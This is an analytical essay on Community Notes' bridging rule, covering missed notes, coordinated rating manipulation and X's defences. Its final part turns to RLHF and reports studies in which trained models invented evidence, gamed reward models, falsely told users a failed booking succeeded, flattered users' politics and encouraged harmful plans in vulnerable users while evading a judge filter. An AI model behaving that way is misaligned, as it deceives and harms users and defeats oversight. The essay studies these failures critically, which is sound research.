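| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
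| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that Community Notes leaves polarising content without notes "by design", whether or not the notes are true. The rule does work this way, but we can't tell from the table how many good notes it stopped, because election notes may be worse than others. *Two Fault Lines* found that 71.2% of notes leaned towards their author's side, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and a bridging score is supposed to reject notes that only one side finds convincing.

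How a note is written also seems to matter. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers seven months of notes up to March 2026. In that period, X displayed 5.7% of human-written political notes, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes and 15.8% of political notes by AI accounts. The AI accounts may have picked easier posts to correct, but a political subject clearly doesn't prevent a note from being displayed.

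### Is the rule to blame for missing notes?

Many false posts have no visible note, often because nobody has written one. The need for agreement, which critics often blame, is responsible only if someone wrote a note, enough people rated it, and the two sides disagreed. By March 2025, X users had requested notes on 1.91 million posts, most of them only once. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that contributors proposed a note for 12.5% of these posts. Even among posts with at least five requests, only 17.1% ended up with a visible note.

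Some notes that do get written go unpublished because too few people rate them. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and X published only 7.76% of them. When *Two Fault Lines* reweights the Greek notes to match the distribution of rating counts across all notes, the rate rises to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate. Of the ten language communities it covers, only Hindi stays below the overall rate after this adjustment. Small language communities therefore seem to need more raters. Lowering the threshold instead would be risky, because an organised group needs fewer members to game the score in a small community.

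A general shortage of raters is a poor explanation for the low success rate of political notes, since politics accounted for 65.2% of the posts with notes in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data but attracted 76.6% of the ratings. Overall, only 18.3% of notes with at least 50 ratings appear in public. That figure may overstate a heavily rated note's chance of publication, because publication brings a note more ratings.

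R Street divided notes labelled Needs More Ratings into those that had too few ratings and those that X's software had blocked because their support was one-sided. Of the roughly 22,500 AI-written notes with the label, 7,040 had too few ratings, so the software must have blocked about two-thirds. The proportion could be different for notes written by people. The label is misleading for a note that already has dozens of ratings and whose supporters are all on one side.

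These causes are much harder to separate on Meta's platforms. By September 2025, contributors had written 15,000 notes and Meta had published 900 of them, or 6%, according to Meta figures quoted by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025). A year later, Mantzarlis looked up every Instagram post that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. He found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for posts on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

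The bridging rule can't explain most of the gap between Meta's 3.0% and X's 20.5%, because both companies require agreement across viewpoints and Meta based its rating system on X's published algorithm. Meta told Mantzarlis that its programme was newer and needed time, and that it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under US fact-checking. Meta's low rate on these posts and its higher daily total can both be true if volunteers and professionals choose different posts to correct. X's older programme still leaves about four in five of these posts without a note, and disagreement between raters could explain more of that shortfall than of the gap between the companies.

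In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 published notes from the month before the 2026 midterms and found that about a quarter (1,669) concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to put off limits to its fact-checkers. Many others added unnecessary context or opinions instead of checking facts. Meta's public data leave out the notes that failed, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether political notes fail more often than others.

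In emergencies, notes can also appear too late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) found that only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton got a visible note on X, after an average of 46 hours. Hurricanes aren't an obviously partisan subject, though false claims about the government's response to them can be. The 46 hours include the time people took to write and rate the notes, and any delay caused by disagreement between raters.

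### What left and right agree about

Agreement between left and right about scams is usually a good sign, but agreement can also come from the sort of shared appeal that the earlier model treats as error. For example, both sides can enjoy a post that falsely blames a foreign country for a crime. Like a warning about fake giveaways, the post gets a high bridging score because few raters sympathise with the target of its anger.

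Errors that both sides believe are harder to notice. Many parents across the political spectrum think that sugar makes children hyperactive, although controlled trials have generally found no such effect. Raters on both sides could reject a note that corrected this myth. Reviewers found that nearly all the vaccine notes they checked were accurate, but vaccines divide Americans, so we can learn little from their result about errors that both sides share.

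People also disagree about things that have little to do with left and right. Community Notes gives each person a position on one axis only, and on any other question its score works much more like a popular vote. We can see this by returning to the simplified example in which a Helpful rating counts as 0.66 after adjustment and a Not Helpful rating as −0.34. Suppose a note contains a slur against a religious minority whose members make up 10% of raters and are equally common on the left and the right. They all rate it Not Helpful and everyone else rates it Helpful. Approval is 90% on both sides, so the line is flat and the score is

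0.9 × 0.66 − 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.56

which is well above the threshold of 0.40. If the model had a separate axis with the minority at one end and everyone else at the other, equally far from zero, the score would be 0.16 and the note would stay hidden. With only the left–right axis, a group that is spread evenly along it needs more than 26% of the raters to block a note. The minority would also need 74% of all raters to approve a note that corrected the slur. Bridging protects the smaller of the two political camps from being outvoted, but it doesn't extend this protection to anyone else.

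*Two Fault Lines* provides evidence that at least one other divide matters in practice. It gives each rater and note a position on a second axis and tests how well the model predicts unseen ratings. The second axis reduced the typical error by 6%, about a quarter of the reduction from the first, while a third axis reduced it by only 0.3%. Positions the model learned from eight other topics also helped predict how people rated notes about COVID and Ukraine, so the second axis reflects something about the raters beyond their interest in a particular subject.

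The paper interprets this axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. That is a reasonable guess from the topics at its extremes, but the paper did not measure trust directly, and some of the variation could come from region or language.

X usually doesn't publish notes that divide people along this second axis. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second axis, compared with 11.7% of those that caused the most. A vaccine note therefore often has to win over people who distrust health agencies as well as people from both parties.

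Adding the second axis to the model wouldn't get these notes published under the current rule, because their intercepts were low whether the model had one axis or two. A designer would also have to change what the rule requires. Requiring agreement across both divides would hide more notes, which would help the minority in the example if the extra axis happened to capture its dispute with everyone else. Accepting agreement across either divide would publish more notes, which would help with vaccines, but no single setting would help in both cases.

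No one at X chooses which disagreement becomes the main axis, because the software learns it from the ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the axis matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied, though in Japan and Brazil that divide also involved attitudes to elites. The most active 1% of raters supply 23.1% of all ratings, so a fairly small group has a large influence on where the axis lies, while a minority whose members rarely rate notes has almost none.

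### When is silence the right result?

Defenders of Community Notes can reply that a note is supposed to stay hidden when the two sides don't agree on it. A visible note appears under someone else's post and looks like a verdict. If partisans could publish notes without their opponents' support, each side would use them against the other, and readers would soon stop trusting any of them. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) adds that approval from diverse viewpoints helps to select corrections that the people most likely to have believed the false claim will accept, and that a correction they reject may not change any minds.

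This reply is strong but incomplete. A hidden note leaves the post as it was, so the system does no worse than if nobody had written the note. But people can learn from a note they don't approve of, as Republicans may have done in the survey by Wojcik and colleagues. A rule that shows a correction only if people approve of it may therefore withhold some corrections that would have informed them.

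Missing labels can also mislead readers. *Two Fault Lines* cites a 2020 experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings look more accurate. If X reliably labels scams but rarely labels election claims, some readers may conclude that the unlabelled election claims have passed a check.

The reply also assumes that something else will deal with the claims on which raters can't agree, so showing no note is easier to defend where professional fact-checkers still work alongside the volunteers. EFCSN (2025), a network of European fact-checking organisations, argues that a design based on consensus works badly for polarising topics, whatever the facts are. Its members have a stake, because notes have already replaced professional fact-checkers on Meta's platforms in the United States. But Meta's own Oversight Board, which advises the company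 on its content policies, reached a similar view in 2026. According to Full Fact, the Board found that the design of Meta's notes may limit how well they can serve as the main response to misinformation, partly because so few appear and they take so long.

The defence mostly fails for feeds, because a feed has no equivalent of a hidden note. If a ranking moves a post about immigration out of the top ten, another post takes its place, and the company has in effect decided that people should see less about immigration. *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022) raised an early objection to ranking content by whether it reduces divisions. A campaign for an unpopular minority's rights usually divides people for years before it persuades them, and a simple bridging score would rank it low throughout. A company can limit the damage by deciding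 separately how much of the feed should be political and using the bridging score only to choose among political posts. It would then have to defend openly how much politics it shows, which a single score for everything lets it avoid.

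## Can coordinated accounts fake agreement across the divide?

Coordinated accounts can fake agreement in simulations, sometimes with fewer than ten ratings, although mainly on notes that were already close to the threshold. In the campaigns that journalists have documented, people used the simpler tactic of voting down notes that had won real agreement, and some of those notes disappeared. Most of X's defences work better against faked agreement than against coordinated downvoting.

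### Where the protection ends

During the Community Notes pilot, Twitter displayed the notes with the most Helpful ratings, regardless of the raters' past behavior, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). A group could game that rule just by being large. Under bridging, extra supporters from one side add little to a note's score, so a group would need accounts that the software places on both sides.

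The software infers each person's viewpoint from past ratings, which people choose themselves. If one group controls accounts on both sides and they all approve of the same note, the model cannot distinguish their agreement from genuine agreement. This is adversarial Goodhart, because the group is manipulating the measure of who disagrees with whom.

Selvam and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus". Their study was a collaboration between Stanford and X, and four of its seven authors work on Community Notes. In their simulation, 100 invented accounts each rated 100 existing notes, and the model spread the accounts from −0.4 to +0.4 on the main axis of disagreement, which covers much of the range of real raters.

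To pass as an opponent, a coordinated account must usually rate notes as an opponent would, which helps the opponents' notes. This help is small, however, because 100 ratings spread over 100 notes do very little for any one of them.

### How many ratings would it take?

Selvam and colleagues took real notes from January 2025 and calculated how many extra ratings would raise each to the 0.40 threshold. They used notes less than two weeks old because X locks a note's status after that.

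| Notes scoring below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift over the threshold |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (the Not Helpful threshold) | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| 0.40 (the Helpful threshold) | 27.2–31.6% |

The lower figure in each range applies if the added raters have positions between −0.4 and +0.4, as the simulated accounts did. The higher figure applies if they can have any position from −1 to +1, the range found among real raters.

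Each row includes the notes in the rows above it, so most of the notes at risk scored between 0.24 and 0.40. These notes were near misses that already had some support not explained by raters' viewpoints. A group would find it much harder to promote a note that nearly everyone dislikes.

Selvam and colleagues call notes below the median "lower quality", but quality here means only the score. Some of these notes may be accurate corrections that one side rejected, and raising the score of one of those would leave readers better informed. The study didn't check which notes were true, so 10.7% measures how easily the score moves, not the share of false notes a group could publish.

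The figures also cover only the core formula, without X's other safeguards, and don't account for how other users would react. On the live system, a note that becomes visible attracts more ratings, which may push it back below the threshold.

Some of the study's other simplifications make manipulation look harder than it is. The researchers added the single most effective rating at each step, but a better combination might need fewer ratings. They also assumed every added rater was average in generosity, although how much a rating counts depends on how generously or harshly the account has rated before.

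Manipulating one note costs an estimated $30 when ten ratings are enough. Nearly all of that is for phone numbers, because X requires each contributor to verify one. A group could reuse its accounts on other notes, which would lower the cost per note but make the coordination easier to detect.

### How a "Not Helpful" rating can raise a score

The same mathematics means that rating a note Not Helpful can sometimes raise its score. Suppose 70 people, roughly the average number for a note, all have a viewpoint of +0.5 and rate a note Helpful. In the earlier picture of a line drawn through the ratings, each rating is a point at a height of 0.66 after adjustment. With the usual penalties, the best line slopes upwards to the right and has a height of about 0.28 at viewpoint zero, so the note stays hidden.

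Now someone at +1, a more extreme member of the same side, rates the note Not Helpful. This adds a point at +1 with a height of −0.34, which pulls the right-hand end of the line down. The 70 points at +0.5 keep the line almost fixed there, so it tilts around that point and its height at zero rises to about 0.33. A Helpful rating from the same person would have raised it only to 0.29.

This makes some sense. If a note's supporters are all on one side but an extreme member of that side dislikes it, perhaps its appeal isn't partisan, and people on the other side might like it too. But this is an inference about people who haven't rated the note. Selvam and colleagues call the property arguably undesirable, and a person who objects to a note would not expect their rating to help it.

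I don't think this is much of a practical threat. It requires the existing raters to be tightly bunched and the new one to be further out on the same side. In the example, X's minimum of four Helpful ratings from each side would still keep the note hidden. The result is more useful as a warning to designers that a rule that sounds like "show what both sides approve of" can respond to individual ratings in ways raters don't intend.

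### Hiding a note takes less disguise

A note needs support from both sides, so a group can hide it by reducing support from just one. Real partisans can do this without pretending to be anyone else.

Suppose everyone on one side approves of a note. In the simplified version of the model without penalties, the note needs 48% approval from the other side to reach 0.40. If 10 of the other side's 20 raters approve, approval is 50% and the note appears. One more Not Helpful rating from that side lowers approval to 10 out of 21, or 47.6%, and the score drops to 0.398.

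In some cases, X keeps showing a note that is already visible until its score falls below 0.39. Under this rule, the note in the example survives one extra Not Helpful rating but not two. The rule stops notes from repeatedly appearing and disappearing, but it provides little protection against even a small group. Selvam and colleagues ran their calculation in reverse on real notes with Helpful status and found that a handful of ratings could bring many of them below 0.40.

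These results cover one note at a time. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Indiana University studied what happens when some raters try to suppress one side's good notes in general. To count the software's mistakes, they needed to know which notes deserved to appear. Real data don't show that, so they invented notes and raters with known characteristics, generated ratings from them, and ran X's published code on those ratings. They did this for more than 15,000 datasets, typically with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings each.

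In the main test, "bad" raters gave the opposite of their honest rating to any note that was good enough to publish and leaned towards a chosen side. They rated everything else honestly. When about 20% of raters behaved this way, the share of good notes on the targeted side that the software published fell from around 20% to around 1%. The other side's notes were hardly affected.

Bad raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress 90% of the targeted side's good notes, depending on how honest raters behaved. Fewer were needed when honest raters were polarised, or when they rated mostly their own side's notes or mostly the other side's.

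Truong and colleagues trace the collapse to X's filter for careless raters, which drops people whose ratings too often differ from the final outcomes. The filter works well while bad raters are rare. Once there are enough of them to change the outcomes, their ratings match those outcomes and the filter keeps them. In the coordinated runs, most of the people it removed were honest. In another test, bad raters targeted good notes on both sides without coordinating, and the filter stopped working when they reached about 12% of raters.

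Bad raters in these simulations had almost no effect on the share of unhelpful notes that got published. The study therefore provides evidence about suppression, but little evidence about whether a group could get its own false notes published.

### How realistic are the simulated raters?

Truong and colleagues simulated raters who chose Helpful, Somewhat Helpful and Not Helpful about as often as real raters on X do. They also matched the pattern of ratings per note and per rater to X's. But they found that many different assumptions about raters would reproduce the same mix of ratings, so we can't tell from the match whether they chose the right amount of polarisation or the right spread between generous and harsh raters.

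With no bad raters in the simulation, the software published about 20% of notes, whereas X publishes about 8%. This gap suggests that the simulation differs from X in an important way. It may contain too many good notes, or its raters may recognise good ones too easily.

Sparse ratings also account for much of the error. Even without bad raters, the software failed to publish 30–40% of good notes in the baseline runs. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. Other settings also differed between these runs, so the number of ratings may not explain the whole gap.

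The bad raters are unrealistic in two ways. They know exactly how helpful each note is, which no real person does. Truong and colleagues also chose them at random, apparently without regard to viewpoint, so the group would include people from both sides of the divide. A real party's supporters would come mostly from one side, and the model would attribute more of their hostility to viewpoint.

However, these raters rate whichever notes the simulation gives them, while a real group can concentrate on the few notes it cares about. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 20% would be about 230,000 people, and a secret campaign of that size is hard to imagine. But in the simulation, 20% of the ratings on an average note is only about 18. I would therefore treat the 5–20% range as evidence that the filter has a breaking point, and use the count of extra ratings from Selvam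 and colleagues to judge how many people a targeted campaign needs.

### What documented campaigns looked like

Five accounts appear to have coordinated during the 2024 UK election to remove corrective notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts, according to Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on these tweets unhelpful. They also posted their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

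An unusually high share of the notes on those tweets lost their visible status. Indicator has not identified who ran the accounts. It reports that some of their arguments were correct and that some of their efforts failed.

The timing and identical wording are good evidence of coordination, but the evidence that it worked is weaker. A prime minister's election tweets attract many sincere partisans, who could also have voted the notes down, so we would expect more of these notes than usual to fail even without coordination. Still, a few ratings can push a note from just above the threshold to below it, and five accounts could supply them.

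Other campaigns have been organized openly. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025, the channel asked subscribers to rate down a note on its own X post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. The note had reached Helpful status about three hours after the post went up, but lost that status roughly 24 hours later. CJR found at least twenty similar requests from Shadow of Ezra and a second channel.

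We can't tell how many subscribers did what the channel asked, or whether the note would have lost its status without them. But with an audience that large, only a tiny share would need to respond. If one subscriber in 10,000 had an eligible account and used it to rate the note, that would be 16 ratings.

In both cases, people seem to have simply voted against notes they disliked. This doesn't show that faked agreement is rare. A successful fake would be much harder to spot than a note disappearing after a public appeal, because it would look like any other note that both sides supported.

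### Which defence answers which weakness?

X combines the core formula with several further checks, which Selvam and colleagues describe.

| Weakness | Check | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The same accounts can rate together on many notes | Software looks for raters whose ratings are suspiciously alike, and can drop them or recalculate scores without them | A group leaves less of a pattern if it targets only a few notes |
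| Very active accounts can influence many scores | A second score leaves out the most active 0.1% of raters | It doesn't affect accounts that rate less often |
| A note could score well with hardly any support from one side | A note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side | Accounts that pose as both sides already meet this condition |
| People choose which notes to rate | Another score uses only ratings that X asked contributors to give | It depends on enough people answering |

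The last of these is the newest, and X introduced it as a result of the study. A group can control how its accounts rate but not whom X asks. Suppose X picked 1% of contributors at random for each note and checked the score against their ratings. To get ten of its accounts into the sample, the group would need about 1,000 accounts instead of ten, and even then it would succeed only a little over half the time. At $3 a month for each phone number, the accounts would cost $3,000 a month instead of $30.

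If X counted only the sampled ratings, it would throw away nearly all the honest ones too, and notes would take much longer to appear. X instead lets everyone rate and uses the sampled ratings as a check. If the two sets of ratings produce scores that differ too much, the note doesn't appear. The hundredfold increase is an example from the researchers' cost model, so the real figure depends on how many contributors X asks. The people who answer aren't quite a random sample, because they choose whether to respond.

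Most of these checks can only keep a note from appearing. They help against faked agreement, but if a campaign has voted down a good note, a high score among solicited raters doesn't bring it back. X also raises the score a note needs from 0.40 to 0.50 when many raters tick a specific objection, such as unreliable sources. This is a sensible way to stop badly sourced notes, but a group that ticks the same boxes could use it to hide a note with fewer ratings than it would otherwise need.

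Detecting correlated raters is more promising against suppression, because X can drop hostile ratings as well as friendly ones. But people who honestly share a viewpoint also rate alike, so the software has to distinguish coordinated accounts from ordinary partisans. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that get published. That would catch only large campaigns, and it requires knowing which way each note leans, which the model estimates poorly in some of the simulations.

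### Should some raters count for more?

Another option is to give careful raters more influence, so that hostile accounts count for less. Goyal and colleagues built a model that does this and tested it by adding false ratings to real data from before the 2024 US election. They formed 100 groups of established raters from one side or the other and had each group reject well-rated notes from the opposite side. The largest test added about 639,000 ratings.

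Their model reduced the movement in the targeted notes' scores by 8–39%, depending on the size of the groups. This measure squares the distance each score moves, which makes the reduction look larger. The square root, which gives the typical distance, fell by only about 4–22%. In the largest test, the typical distance fell from 0.57 to 0.48 standard deviations.

The model did much better at detecting raters who were bad all the time, such as those who clicked at random or always chose Helpful. A group that rates carefully for months and dishonestly on a few notes is harder to detect. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a reputation score gives people a reason to manipulate it. The score is another proxy, and an account can build up a good reputation to exploit later.

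Reputation can also change the ratings honest people give. In September 2022, Twitter began basing contributors' permission to write notes on how well their ratings matched the final outcomes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the main axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

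Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that people in the minority started rating as they expected the majority to. If so, the defence weakens the signal it is meant to protect, which is approval from both sides. That approval is informative because the two sides make different mistakes, and it becomes less informative when one side copies the other.

However, the evidence for this explanation is only moderate. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, just after the rule changed, which may have affected who took part and what they argued about. The researchers found a larger shift among people who had been rating before October than among those who joined later, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. A weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people had become fairer, as the rule's designers presumably hoped.

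Alimohammadi and colleagues propose rewarding consistency instead of agreement. Their method gives more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the model accounts for viewpoint and generosity, even if they often disagree with the outcome. Goyal and colleagues examined a very similar weighting and rejected it because it gave the most influence to extreme partisans, whose ratings are the easiest to predict. I find this objection fairly convincing. Accounts built to imitate a viewpoint would presumably be predictable too, so the method could give more weight to the accounts it should discount.

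### What the defences cost in speed and openness

X could make manipulation harder by raising the threshold or requiring more ratings, but either change would delay good notes. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes that take more than about two days to appear hardly reduce a post's total reposts. Requiring raters to prove they are human would slow honest volunteers too. X already requires a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. Stricter identity checks would make accounts more expensive, but some honest people couldn't or wouldn't complete them.

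Secrecy would help in some ways. X publishes its code, and its ratings data after 48 hours, so a group can estimate how the model scores its accounts. Without the data, the group would have to guess.

But the same openness let Selvam and colleagues find the weakness and Truong and colleagues test the filter. Truong and colleagues studied X because neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers access to its data or algorithm. Meta's public data still leave out failed notes, so outsiders couldn't use the data to find out which notes a group had voted down on Facebook or Instagram.

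## What happens when AI models are trained to win human approval?

Training an AI model to win approval can make it more convincing without making it more correct, especially when whoever judges its answers can't check them. In recent experiments, models invented evidence, agreed with users' existing beliefs and padded their answers with citations, because doing so raised their scores. None of these experiments used raters from opposed political camps, so we can only infer whether such raters would have caught these failures, and the answer seems to vary a lot between failures.

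### How approval becomes a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. People rank several of the model's answers, for example by how harmful they are.
2. If more than one person ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
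4. They repeatedly adjust the first model so that it gives answers the reward model scores highly.

The reward model scores answers in place of people because training needs scores for far more answers than people could read. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and whether the reward model scores it highly. Training directly raises only the reward model's score, so it can go wrong if the reward model mispredicts what people approve of or if people approve of wrong answers.

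A bridging version of RLHF would change only how developers combine the rankings, for example by using the lower of the two camps' approval instead of an average. This might help when people approve of wrong answers for partisan reasons, but it wouldn't make the reward model better at predicting which answers people will approve of.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a reward model mispredicts its raters. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

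They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured drift from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if every answer is exactly as likely as before, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R follows

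best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly overoptimisation eats into them. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out the whole curve. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Answers to choose from | Drift, d | Gold reward, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
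| 40 | 1.65 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Searching through 60,000 answers loses nearly all of that benefit, even though the winning answer has the highest proxy score in the table. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but did not overoptimise more.

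Later work has found the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their own contribution is to add the amount of rating data to the law. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

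√(min(log M, K))

While K is smaller than log M, the model hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, that information is used up, and further drift mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold reward. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in that peak, and still explained about 95% when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

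√(log M) grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases it only from 2.5 to 3.6. This would be mildly encouraging for a bridging reward in which one camp supplies few ratings. If one camp supplied 100,000 comparisons and the other 10,000, the values would be 3.4 and 3.0, so the smaller camp's reward model wouldn't be hopelessly behind.

But the noise in this experiment was random, and more comparisons wouldn't remove a bias that both camps share. These experiments can't show that problem because they treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this omission and mention raters who choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

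Using raters from opposing political sides would not have prevented the overoptimisation in these curves. A reward model that predicts cross-partisan approval also makes prediction errors, and training a model against it would likewise reward exploiting them.

### Do models learn to defend wrong answers?

Wen and colleagues used real people to study what happens when judges make mistakes. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Judges earned more money for correct judgements.

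| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the story model's invented quotations and statistics were more believable, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people ran.

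These results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran part of the study and examined its code. They found that the training software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 480. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so training could reward almost nothing except persuasive argument.

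When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They tested only the general reward model on the story task and did not repeat the human study. When they used the newer model with the cut stories, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on other details as well.

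The two studies together suggest that training favours persuasion when the truth can't be determined, and accuracy when being right is the easier way to get a high score. Both conditions occur in political argument. In a minute, a rater can check whether a quotation is real, but probably can't check a claim about how a tariff affected prices.

Evaluators from two political camps would have helped little with the stories, because neither camp had a stake in the answers and both would have had the same three-minute limit. Even on a partisan question, a camp's motivation to find flaws wouldn't help much if spotting them took expertise.

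*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

Opposed raters would probably catch some of these faults more often than others. A Republican has reason to object to an unverified claim or a selective use of facts (paltering) that hurts Republicans. But empty rhetoric about bringing people together gives neither side a reason to object, and a phrase such as "some experts believe" can make a sentence acceptable to both sides by removing most of its content. A bridging reward might therefore reduce paltering but encourage vagueness.

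### Telling each user what they want to hear

Some developers also want to train on feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, because it is free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They simulated users with language models and repeatedly retrained a chatbot on the conversations that got especially good or bad feedback.

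The chatbot began as a safety-trained model that almost always behaved properly. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging simulated therapy clients to use drugs or steal when they said they wanted to. In another setting, users reacted badly when told that a booking tool had failed, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. When users asked political questions, it inferred their opinions from the wording and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinions were.

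In a further test, Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy clients easy to manipulate. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, even when they made up 2% of users. It encouraged these clients' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were often no worse than before training.

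The researchers designed these settings so that bad behaviour would earn approval, and the simulated users were less varied than real people. The study shows that models can learn to find and exploit a small vulnerable group, but it does not show how often this happens. Micah Carroll, who worked on both studies, takes the general risk seriously. Chandna and colleagues write that training on user feedback, which they distinguish from training on the judgements of paid raters, has already led production systems to mislead people.

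The political result shows that a bridging score has to be based on both parties' ratings of the same answer. A chatbot answers each user privately, so it can please both a Democrat and a Republican by agreeing with each in separate conversations. If 95% of users in each party approve of the answers they receive, the lower of the two approval rates is 95%, even though the chatbot has only flattered people.

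If raters from both parties had to judge the same answer, one written to please Democrats might get 95% approval from Democrats and 5% from Republicans, for a score of 5%. So opposed raters would have caught this failure, but only if they saw what the chatbot told the other side. Community Notes have an advantage over personalised chat here because all raters see the same text.

The vulnerable 2% are a harder case, since they could belong to either party. Other users see only sensible advice and have no reason to complain. To catch the problem, a developer would have to show the answers given to vulnerable users to someone else, who wouldn't need to hold opposing political views.

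Williams and colleagues had another language model judge the conversations and remove the bad ones before training. The filter helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that got past it. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Adding a second judge may therefore remove the obvious failures but leave those the judge can't recognise.

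### Persuading a sceptic

A bridging score mostly rewards winning over people who are inclined to disagree. An experiment with a simulated juror gives some idea of what that incentive can lead to.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to argue for conviction in criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims with no basis in it. As prosecutor, the model had three turns to persuade a larger language model acting as a juror. Its reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, and did not depend on honesty.

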